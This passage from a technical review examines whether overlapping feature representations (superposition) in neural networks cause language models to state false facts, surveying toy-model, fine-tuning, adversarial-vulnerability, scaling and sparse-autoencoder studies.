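If all features become rarer together, sharing dimensions adds less to the loss, so the network can represent more of them. But if only one feature becomes rarer, representing it lowers the average loss by less, so the network is less likely to devote capacity to it.

Elhage and colleagues tested the second effect with five equally important features in two dimensions, each present on 5% of inputs. The best arrangement of the features' directions was a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other directions moved toward it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement gave it no direction and placed the other four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

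As with the earlier pentagon, some features must overlap positively when there are more than 2m of them. The resulting cross-talk raises the loss whenever a common feature appears, while including a rare feature helps only when that feature appears. With 2m features or fewer, a much rarer feature can still be worth keeping.

Training often got stuck in the pentagon when the pairs were better, or in the pairs when the pentagon was better, so whether a network keeps a rare feature can also depend on its starting weights.

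If facts compete for capacity in the same way, a language model would represent common facts well, less common ones with some interference, and the rarest not at all, even though they were in its training data. In a test, a dropped fact would look like one missing from that data. But any memory with limited capacity that minimises average error would also drop rare facts first, so poor recall of rare facts doesn't point to overlap in particular.

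Dropping a feature also causes a different error from making it share dimensions with other features. For a dropped feature, the toy network outputs its average value whatever else is present. The closest equivalent in a language model would be giving the most common answer for that type of question. Interference between features that share dimensions would instead make the answer change with the context.

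### Storing examples instead of features

The networks above trained on a constant supply of new random inputs, so memorising any particular input would not have reduced their error. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on fixed datasets of different sizes. With a small dataset, the network stored individual training examples in superposition, and the examples' activation vectors formed the regular shapes that features had formed in the earlier networks. With a large dataset, it represented features instead. Its error on new inputs was highest at dataset sizes in between.

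This result matters for closed-book hallucination because a person's birthday is more like a single example than a feature that recurs across many inputs. It suggests that isolated facts can be in superposition too. But the networks reconstructed inputs they were given, so the experiment doesn't test whether overlap between examples leads a network to recall the wrong fact.

### Overlap that helps

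Elhage and colleagues mostly used independent features, but they also trained a few networks on features that tend to occur together. The networks gave these features perpendicular directions when there was room and placed them side by side when there wasn't. If the features were also fairly common, the networks merged them and kept only their sum. An input with the values 1 and 0 then gives a readout of 0.5 for both features.

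Real text has much richer correlations. In the word-list networks of Prieto and colleagues, where "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", surrounding words also helped to reconstruct "Beatles". When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely recovered it, with an R² score near zero. In real passages the score was above 0.5, because words such as the band members' surnames also raised the readout for "Beatles". The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles".

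This could easily have produced false memories of the Beatles in passages that contained related words but not the name. The network limited these errors with a negative bias and the ReLU, so moderate supporting evidence wasn't enough on its own.

Prieto and colleagues found this helpful kind of overlap mainly in networks with few dimensions or with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Treating cross-talk as noise requires nearly every represented feature to have a direction with a length of about one, so the squared lengths add up to about d. If the network instead captures the main patterns of co-occurrence, the squared lengths add up to only m. Weight decay favours the second solution because its weights are smaller.

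As Prieto and colleagues widened the network, the months moved from a circle, in which neighbouring months overlapped, towards perpendicular directions. Roman numerals were still arranged in order at a width where the months no longer formed a circle. So a single network can use overlap as evidence for some features while keeping others separate.

If language models use overlap in this way too, removing it could cost them correct answers as well as prevent errors.

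### Shared neurons without a shortage of width

A network's starting weights can also make its neurons polysemantic, even when every feature could have its own dimension. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many dimensions as features. The random starting weights sometimes placed several features closest to the same neuron. Noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, then kept them there.

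A neuron in a trained network may therefore be polysemantic because of its starting weights. Widening the layer wouldn't necessarily fix this, because these networks already had spare width.

### Splitting neurons at a fixed number of weights

Widening a network reduces crowding, but it also adds weights that can store information. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) added neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

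For their main task, Kong and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons on 32 yes-or-no inputs in eight groups of four. The network had to answer "yes" if every input in at least one group was present, so each group acted as a feature. They then split each neuron into two, and each new neuron kept the weights from a different half of the inputs. The split duplicated some output weights, so they removed the smallest weights until the network had as many as before, and then continued training.

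| Network | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|
| Original, eight neurons | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 88.7% |
| Split so that each group stays together | 99.4% |

A short calculation suggests why a random split helps. Two groups collide inside a new neuron only if all eight of their inputs land in the same half, which has a chance of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. But a new neuron can detect a group only if all four of the group's inputs land in it. When an original neuron is split, a given group stays together with probability 1/8, so roughly a third of the groups are split up in all eight original neurons. That may be why random splitting helped less than splitting by group.

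The gains were largest when the network had few neurons relative to its number of features. In further tests on this task, splitting raised the features' capacities, and accuracy rose with them. Random splitting also improved image classifiers. On one 100-class image dataset, split networks matched ordinary ones that had at least 1.2 times as many nonzero weights.

This is some of the best evidence that crowding can cause errors separately from the number of weights, but it has two weaknesses. First, splitting by group gives the network information about the task, because someone has to know which inputs belong together. The random split mostly avoids this problem, so its gain of ten percentage points is the better estimate. Second, the positions of the zeros can carry information, so the number of nonzero weights doesn't fully measure memory. Extra neurons also let the network compute functions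 it couldn't before.

Adding neurons wasn't enough by itself, though. Accuracy was generally lower when the new neurons could share inputs than when their inputs were separate, even with the same number of new neurons and nonzero weights. Kong and colleagues have not tested transformers, and none of their tasks involved recalling facts.

### Small changes that cause large errors

Overlap also gives an attacker more ways to change a readout when building an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. Without overlap, only a change to a feature itself can affect that feature's readout, but overlap lets tiny changes to many other features add up and affect it too.

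In the earlier example of 800 features spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the total squared overlap per feature is 7. An input change of length 0.1 can therefore shift one readout by up to 0.1 × √8, or about 0.28, before any ReLU, compared with at most 0.1 if the features didn't overlap. The maximum squared error is eight times as large, which equals the number of features per dimension.

Elhage and colleagues measured something similar in their trained networks. With attacks limited to a tenth of the average input length, vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. However, sparsity was changing at the same time.

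Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) controlled the crowding more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their networks received evidence for each of d classes, compressed it to m dimensions, and had to identify the class with the most evidence. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

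The Paris example shows how such an attack works. Suppose the three features are classes, and an input has evidence of 1 for French and none for the others. The readouts are 1 for French and 0.6 for Paris. The smallest change to the evidence that makes the two readouts equal adds 0.17 to Paris, subtracts 0.17 from French and adds 0.33 to museum. A slightly larger change makes the network answer "Paris", although French still has by far the most evidence. Museum is neither the right answer nor the one the network gives, but it changes the most because it leaks into Paris and not into French.

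The attacks that Stevinson and colleagues found by automated search closely matched this kind of calculation, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 between the actual and predicted changes (1 is a perfect match). When m equalled d, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. As d increased with m fixed, the networks became steadily easier to attack.

The pattern of overlap also determined whether an attack on one network worked on another. Networks trained from different starting points arranged independent features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the features were strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

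Stevinson and colleagues conclude from experiments on image classifiers that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability to adversarial attacks but not necessary. They placed a narrow layer before the output of classifiers with ten classes, then measured how closely the overlaps between classes matched the way attacks shifted the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference in that layer was not the only weakness.

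### How these errors compare with hallucination

In the attacked networks, interference raises a wrong answer's score above the right one's, as the crowding account requires. The error can't be seen in the network's output, because the wrong class has the highest score, just as a correct class would. The transfer results also suggest a test. If overlap learned from similar text causes hallucinations, different language models should tend to give the same wrong answers to the same questions.

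But Stevinson and colleagues note that an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in natural inputs. Language models give false birthdays in response to ordinary questions, so anyone who attributes these errors to crowding has to show that ordinary questions activate harmful combinations often enough to cause them.

The tasks differ as well. The toy networks receive all the information they need in the input, and their errors come from compressing it. Answering closed-book questions is closer to the task of the earlier matrix memory, which had to retrieve Ana's birth month from its weights.

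Many of the toy networks' errors also don't resemble false statements. A network can reconstruct a feature too weakly or miss one that was present, and for a feature it has dropped, it outputs the same average value every time. The attacked classifiers do output a specific wrong answer, but they have no option to abstain.

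## Experiments that vary how many facts a model must hold

Researchers train transformers on made-up facts to study how models recall facts from their weights, rather than how they compress an input. Because the facts are made up, the researchers know exactly which ones each model has seen. They can then add facts or shrink the model until it can no longer recall them all.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

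Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that a well-trained transformer can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that their models reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models in the GPT family can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They used random data, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the dataset grew, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at a limit that depended on the model's size.

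The figures differ because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the information in facts. A model that learns facts from text also has to learn how the text is structured, which takes up parameters without adding to their count. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model retained about its data, whether or not a question could elicit it.

Both figures also depend on the model and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of very small transformers.

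Even at the lowest of these rates, 0.8 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 750 million birthdays at 8.5 bits each, if it stored nothing else and needed no memory to recognise the names. Real models store much more than birthdays, and most obscure facts appear in their training data far fewer than 100 times. Still, a shortage of total memory doesn't obviously explain why a large model would get a fairly well-known fact wrong. These measurements also give no information about overlap, because they measure how much a model stores, not how it arranges it.

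### Which wrong answers a crowded model gives

Ravfogel and colleagues examined the wrong answers of a one-layer transformer. They gave it the task from their theorem, with 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. All the relations shared one pool of 4,096 attributes, so an answer alone did not show which relation it belonged to.

In one version of the network, training could adjust the subjects' vectors. In the other, these vectors stayed frozen at their random starting values, so the network had to store the facts in its other weights. With 16 relations, the version with trainable vectors recalled all 65,536 facts at a width of 128, while the frozen version needed a width of 512.

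The gap between the learned and frozen versions widened with more subjects. In tests with eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects, the width needed by the learned version grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theory predicts. The width needed by the frozen version grew in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP had a fixed 64 neurons, and roughly with the square root of that number when the MLP widened along with the rest of the network.

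Another test checked where the learned version stored its facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained network, made up a new set of facts, and calculated subject vectors that should encode them. Given these vectors, the network answered many of the new questions correctly without further training. The MLP had therefore learned a general way to pick one attribute out of a subject's vector, and the vector held the facts.

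They then made the network too narrow and counted three kinds of error that their construction predicts: naming another attribute of the same subject, giving the answer for a similar subject, and naming an attribute similar to the right one. "Similar" means among the ten nearest vectors.

| Subject vectors | Width | Correct | Errors naming another attribute of the subject | Errors from a similar subject | Errors naming a similar attribute | Median rank of the right answer when wrong |
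|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 124 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7 |
| Random wrong answers | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% | about 2,048 |

Between 84% and 89% of the learned version's errors at widths 24, 32 and 48 were of one of these kinds, and nearly all of those named another attribute of the same subject. At width 48, the network gave the right attribute an average probability of 36% and the subject's 15 other attributes a combined 34%. The theory predicts this mixture when attributes have to share dimensions.

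The error rate alone is weak evidence for overlap. The learned network with width 48 was short of memory as well as dimensions, and either shortage could explain why it was wrong 41% of the time. The 65,536 answers take 12 bits each, or about 786,000 bits in total, and the network has roughly 410,000 weights. Storing every fact would therefore take about 1.9 bits per weight, which is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's limit.

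But a shortage of memory doesn't predict which wrong answers the network gives. If the network had simply lost some facts, about one in 270 of its wrong guesses would be another attribute of the same subject.

An ideally compressed memory wouldn't make these errors either. One subject's 16 answers take 192 bits. Discarding which relation each answer belongs to saves about 44 bits, but guessing among the 16 answers is then right only about 6% of the time. Discarding fewer than four answers entirely saves the same 44 bits, and the memory is still right about 77% of the time. A memory that used its bits well would therefore lose some facts outright before it mixed up the relations. This suggests that the errors come from how the network arranged its facts.

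The frozen networks support this interpretation, because they were about as accurate as the learned ones but mixed up relations much less often. They still mixed them up far more often than chance, probably because two questions about the same person share that person's vector even when the vector holds no facts.

Ravfogel and colleagues say their results are reminiscent of a language model that confuses one capital city with another, but only about 3% of the learned networks' errors were of this kind, where the answer belongs to a similar subject. The networks' most common error was more like naming a country's president when asked for its capital. Language models may seldom make that error because presidents and capitals are different types of answer, a clue that the researchers deliberately removed from their experiment. Ravfogel and colleagues leave the test on pretrained models to future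 work.

### Adding thousands of facts to a pretrained model

Wang and colleagues tested larger models by fine-tuning them, which means training an existing model further on new data. Each fact in the new data linked a randomly generated name to a digit from 0 to 9, so a guess would be wrong 90% of the time. The models learned between 512 and 28,672 of these facts.

The models stored the facts in a LoRA adapter. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the model's weight matrices, and training adjusts only the thin matrices. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in the first thin matrix, so an adapter of rank 64 has 16 times as many trainable weights as one of rank 4.

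The table shows the errors of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on questions about facts it had seen. The numbers in brackets are estimates of how many facts it knew, assuming that it knew a share s of the facts and guessed on the rest, which makes the error rate 0.9(1 − s).

| Facts trained | Errors at rank 4 (facts known) | Errors at rank 16 (facts known) | Errors at rank 64 (facts known) |
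|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% (480) | 3% (490) | 2% (500) |
| 2,048 | 12% (1,780) | 5% (1,940) | 3% (1,980) |
| 8,192 | 70% (1,780) | 38% (4,720) | 11% (7,240) |
| 28,672 | 88% (510) | 86% (1,210) | 71% (5,990) |

More facts led to more errors, and a higher adapter rank delayed the increase, as Wang and colleagues expected from a limit on memory. Three other models with adapters of rank 16 followed the same pattern: Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a version of Qwen-32B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The four models were wrong on 29% to 43% of questions with 8,192 facts, and on 82% to 86% with 28,672. The DeepSeek version was wrong about 90% of the time on names it had never seen, however many facts it had been trained on, so the models hadn't found a way to predict the digits.

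The bracketed numbers are harder to explain by limited memory. At ranks 4 and 16, the number of known facts was far lower after training on 28,672 facts than after training on 8,192. At rank 64, the fall is within the uncertainty. If memory were the only limit, the model could have stored as many facts as before and left out the rest. Spreading the memory evenly over all the facts wouldn't cause the fall either. In the earlier example of a 160-bit memory that shares its bits among all the facts it is given, the number of known facts, after the same correction for guessing, rises from about 140 when it is given 500 facts to about 380 when it is given 5,000.

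The adapters also seem to have had enough weights. The 28,672 digits amount to about 95,000 bits. A rank-4 adapter on the matrices that Wang and colleagues chose has about 3 million weights, based on Qwen3-8B's published dimensions. It therefore needed to store only 0.03 bits per weight, which is far below every measured capacity, although nobody has shown that an adapter can use its weights as efficiently as a whole network.

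An adapter's rank is only a proxy for its memory. Wang and colleagues warn against equating rank with the number of bits in their theory, since the choice of matrices, the optimisation and the model's architecture also affect how much an adapter can hold. A higher rank may also make the same facts easier to learn in a given amount of training.

Too little training is a possible cause of the errors. Qwen3-8B saw each fact 20 times (two sentences, ten passes through the data), and the other models saw each fact 16 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 exposures to reach even 1 bit per parameter. Twenty exposures were enough for 512 facts, so a lack of repetition can't be the whole explanation, but a longer list may need more repetitions of each fact. New facts could also be overwriting old ones in the shared weights, which would be interference. The experiment can't separate these causes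 because it didn't test longer training or measure how the facts overlapped.

Rewording a question added errors even when the adapter held few facts. With 512 facts, the DeepSeek version was wrong on 3.5% of direct questions, 15% of paraphrased ones and 19% of those that described the relation differently. With 8,192 facts, the rates were 33%, 57% and 63%. The gap at 512 facts is unlikely to come from a shortage of memory, because the same adapter answered nearly all the direct questions correctly. It looks more like what Calderon and colleagues saw in their tests, where models had encoded some facts but couldn't produce them under every prompt.

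In the last test, each underlying fact determined the answers to ten questions, so 28,672 questions depended on only 2,868 independent facts. This lowered the error from 87% to 56%. The theory predicts a drop because the model has less to store, but the predicted drop is larger. Models that learned 8,192 unrelated facts were wrong only 45% of the time, so if only the number of independent facts mattered, the error with 2,868 should have been below 45%.

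### New facts that damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that when language models learn new facts in fine-tuning, they begin to give wrong answers to questions they used to answer correctly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced this finding and looked for the cause.

They sorted questions about Wikipedia facts, such as the capital of a country, by how reliably a model could answer them. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it didn't know. They measured forgetting by testing the model on other known facts left out of the training. Accuracy on these facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the training included only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

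Two larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, ended 11 to 12 points below the accuracy they reached when training on known facts alone, compared with 18 points for the small model. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model had known less reliably, by about 21 points in the small model.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The behavioural explanation is that training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess. The capacity explanation is that new facts push out old ones because the model is nearly full. The interference explanation is that learning a fact about one subject changes the model's answers about subjects with similar representations.

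To compare the effects of guessing, limited capacity and interference, researchers taught the model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had names recombined from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Guessing and limited capacity should do about equal damage in both cases, because the number of new facts and the form of the questions are the same. Interference should do more damage when the new names resemble real ones.

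The model learned all the new facts, whether the places had name-like or random identifiers. With a million places, name-like identifiers reduced accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while random ones reduced it by no more than 4 points at any scale. The model was not close to its capacity for facts, since it could learn a million more with so little loss of accuracy when the identifiers were random.

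Kaplan and colleagues also created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like string with pieces of an identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the new names and its vectors for real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| New names | Average similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
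|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined place names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This comes close to an experiment that would test the crowding account, because the overlap changes while the model, the number of facts and the training procedure stay the same.

The earlier matrix memory suggests why overlap matters. Suppose the model takes one small training step on a new subject j whose answer is a. To a first approximation, the score of any answer y for an old subject h changes by

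$$\eta\; u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u})\; (e_j \cdot e_h)$$

where η is the size of the step and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The old subject enters only through its overlap with the new one. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. The model forgets where Milan is once Greece overtakes Italy.

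When there are many new facts, their effects on an old fact partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the typical disturbance grows with η√(S/m), where S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old subject. Forgetting becomes likely when the disturbance is large compared with the right answer's lead over other answers. This would explain why facts the model knew less reliably were forgotten more, since their lead is probably smaller.

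Taken literally, the formula doesn't fit the measured similarities. With a similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers would have an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places can't have an S above 10,000. By the formula, the identifiers should have caused more forgetting, but they caused less than half as much. The overlap that matters must be much smaller than 0.45 for identifiers, perhaps because all the model's vectors share a component that doesn't help distinguish places. Kaplan and colleagues present their account as qualitative and claim only that it predicts which kinds of names cause more forgetting.

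Changes inside the model also fit the interference explanation. The vectors for real places drifted by about 5% when the model learned identifiers and by about 11% when it learned name-like places. Drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after.

They propose self-distillation as a remedy. They first train the model on known facts for one pass and save a copy. Then they add the new facts and penalise the model whenever its output probabilities move away from the copy's. This cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Penalising changes to the weights helped only when the penalty was strong enough to block new learning as well. They explain that interference acts through particular changes to the outputs, while a penalty on the weights treats every change alike.

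Updating only the attention layers also works when the model doesn't need to learn new facts. Trained this way, the model learned about 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Both methods also worked on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. After fine-tuning on 15,000 of its examples, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard training, 1.7 below with self-distillation and 0.9 below with attention-only training.

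These results are strong evidence that overlap between representations can make a language model state false facts, but the overlap needn't come from crowding. The model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly because both look like names of cities, and a much wider model might do the same. The experiment also concerns facts that the model stated correctly before fine-tuning but not after, so it doesn't establish that overlap causes the errors that remain after the original training, when the model learns millions of facts together.

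### Changing the mixture of training data

What a model retains also depends on what else it has to learn. Xu and colleagues trained small transformers, with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters, on facts about made-up entities. Some were basic facts, such as "Alice's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Carol". Others were derived facts, such as "Alice's grandmother is Carol", which follow from the basic ones by a rule. They kept the number of basic facts at 24,704 and varied the share of derived facts in the training data from 25% to 95%.

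To measure false beliefs, they lowered the threshold for accepting a statement until the model accepted every true one, then counted the false alternatives to the basic facts that it also accepted. Small and medium-sized models generally accepted the fewest false alternatives at intermediate mixtures, while larger models did well across a wider range of mixtures. So extra training data can make a small model worse at recognising facts, even when all of it is true and consistent with what the model already learned. This measure is sensitive to outliers, though, because a single poorly learned fact can lower the threshold for every other statement.

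Xu and colleagues relate their results to a study by Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), who mixed random facts with a more complex source of data and found that a small change in the proportions can abruptly change how much a model learns from each. A model with limited capacity gains most by using that capacity on the source where the loss falls fastest, and the mixture determines which source that is. The toy networks similarly changed abruptly when a feature's importance changed slightly.

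Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) showed that removing some of the training data can help a model make better use of limited memory for facts. Pruning makes the model store facts selectively, which it might not do otherwise. If a lack of selective storage also caused the fall in learned facts in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model should learn more facts when trained on a selection of the 28,672 than when trained on all of them.

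### Which experiments isolate overlap

An experiment can separate the effects of overlap from those of memory by changing the overlap while keeping the number of facts and parameters fixed, or by checking for errors that overlap would cause but a simple loss of memory wouldn't.

| Experiment | What changed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Size of the model and of a random dataset | A limit on memory |
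| Ravfogel and colleagues | Width, and whether the subjects' vectors could learn | Overlap, because of the pattern of errors |
| Wang and colleagues | Number of facts and rank of the adapter | A limit on how many facts an adapter learns, from memory, training or interference |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Similarity between new and old subjects | Overlap, though not necessarily from crowding |
| Xu and colleagues | Mixture of data, number of rules and size of the model | Competition for limited memory |

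Ravfogel and colleagues produced overlap by giving a one-layer network too little room for a set of random facts. Kaplan and colleagues used real language models, but produced overlap by choosing similar names instead of limiting room. None of these experiments changed a language model's width while keeping its total memory fixed.

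## Evidence of crowding inside trained language models

Crowding in an ordinary language model is easiest to look for in the output layer, because researchers know exactly how many things that layer has to represent. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output layer has one vector for each token, and it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation vector. Many models have more than 50,000 tokens and at most several thousand dimensions, so their token vectors have to overlap.

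### Loss falls as models get wider

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that wider models predict text better in large part because their features overlap less. They started with the network from Elhage and colleagues that compresses and reconstructs lists of features. Their largest version had 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay made the network drop the less common features, while a reversed form pushed the length of every feature's direction towards one, so the network represented them all.

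When the network dropped features, almost all of its loss came from the dropped ones, and how fast the loss fell with width depended on how common those features were. When the network represented every feature, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. At the same width, networks with more superposition also had a lower loss, so sharing dimensions raised the loss less than leaving features out.

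The 1/m comes from the same geometry as the Welch bound. When evenly spread directions far outnumber the m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is roughly 1/m. The loss was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features, which matches the earlier cross-talk variance of k/m.

In ordinary text, a token's frequency is about inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common token appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. With 50,000 tokens, widening a model from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would cut its loss by about 18% if it represented only the most common tokens, one per dimension, and by half if it represented all of them with evenly spread overlap.

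Liu and colleagues then measured the loss of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four collections of text. Some loss remains at any width, because text is partly unpredictable. They therefore fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{m^a} + L_0$$

with the same C and a for every model, and a separate L₀ for each combination of family and text collection. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cuts the first term by about 47%. From published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

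These exponents are close to what strong superposition predicts, but they don't show that overlap causes the loss, because the wider models also had more parameters. In the Chinchilla family, the number of parameters grew as m to the power 2.52, so a model twice as wide had almost six times as many. The fit therefore can't separate the effect of overlap from the effect of memory. Wider models also tend to have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from how those layers process text. They expect that part to shrink at a similar rate, but they didn't measure it.

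They also found that the average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. This adds little evidence of crowding, because random vectors follow the same rule and so an untrained output layer would show the same trend.

Tokens are also unusually easy features to pack together, because only one token comes next and so two tokens rarely interfere by being active at once. The study didn't examine the middle layers, which have to represent many features at the same time. Its loss is also averaged over all tokens, including commas and words like "the", so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer factual errors.

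### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

For the middle layers, nobody has a list of features like the list of tokens, so researchers try to learn one with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder has a dictionary of directions. Its first half computes a value f_i for each entry in the dictionary, using weighted sums and a ReLU, and its second half adds up the directions scaled by those values to give a reconstruction ĥ. If the directions have length one, training minimises

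$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the best-known early attempt on a large model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Many entries were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

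| Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Entries that activated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

Anthropic didn't publish the model's width, but no well-known language model has layers anywhere near a million dimensions wide. So if each entry were a feature of the model, superposition would be certain. However, the researchers chose the size of each dictionary before training it, and the number of entries that activated kept growing with that size.

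Feature splitting, in which several entries divide up a single feature, is one reason a dictionary can have more entries than the model has features. For instance, one dictionary might have separate entries for different breeds of dog, while another has a single entry for dogs.

The penalty can also produce extra entries by combining features. Suppose a ten-dimensional layer represents five colours and five shapes along ten perpendicular directions, and every input shows one coloured shape. A red square has the value 1 for "red" and 1 for "square", so with a dictionary of the ten true features, the penalty is 2λ. An entry for "red square" that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with a single value of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary of 25 coloured shapes, and a researcher would find 25 meaningful directions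 in a ten-dimensional layer that has no superposition.

Experiments support these doubts. In *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), Miller, Draye and Schölkopf cite work in which researchers rebuilt a dictionary's entries from a smaller set, and other work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points learned substantially different entries. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values, yet scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features.

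A dictionary can also miss features. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers call this unexplained part "dark matter". It could consist of rare features, structure that isn't a sum of directions, or errors made by the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete, and found that rarer concepts needed a larger dictionary to get their own entry. Obscure facts are therefore among the things a dictionary is most likely to miss.

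The dictionaries also give a rough idea of k, the number of features active at once, because each used fewer than 300 entries per token on average. If 300 features with random directions were active in a layer with 10,000 dimensions (a guess, since the real width is unpublished), the cross-talk would have a standard deviation of about 0.17. With the earlier threshold of 0.5, a layer storing 11.7 million features would then produce about 23,000 false activations per token. A model seems unlikely to work with that many, so at least one of these assumptions is probably wrong. The model may have fewer features than the dictionary has entries, or it may arrange or read them better than this calculation assumes.

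### Interference between unrelated features

Even if dictionary entries aren't exactly the model's features, researchers can test whether overlap between them affects what the model writes. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, did this with two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, for which public dictionaries with 32,768 entries were available. The experiment had four steps:

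1. Measure the interference between two entries as the cosine similarity of their directions.
2. Have a language model describe each entry in words, and group entries with similar descriptions.
3. Choose a target entry, and add the direction of an entry from a different group to the model's activations.
4. Measure how far the model's predictions for the next token move towards words related to the target.

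The predictions moved further when the two directions overlapped more, even after the researchers controlled for how similar the two descriptions were. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M.

Adding one direction to a model's activations necessarily changes the readout of any direction that overlaps with it. The experiment shows that this change can persist through the remaining layers and affect the output. But the researchers tuned how much of each direction they added to get a clear effect, and ordinary text may never move the activations that far along a single direction.

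In a second method, Gong and colleagues replaced the dictionary direction with one calculated from the model's gradients, using words that strongly activate the interfering entry. Gradients measure how sensitive one quantity in a network is to small changes in another. Pushing along these directions had roughly ten times the effect, but the effect depended much less on how far the two entries overlapped. Pushing along the target's own gradient direction was even less effective than pushing along an interfering entry's. Gong and colleagues suggest that dictionary entries may be partly arbitrary, in which case the overlap between entries is an imperfect measure of the overlap between the model's features.

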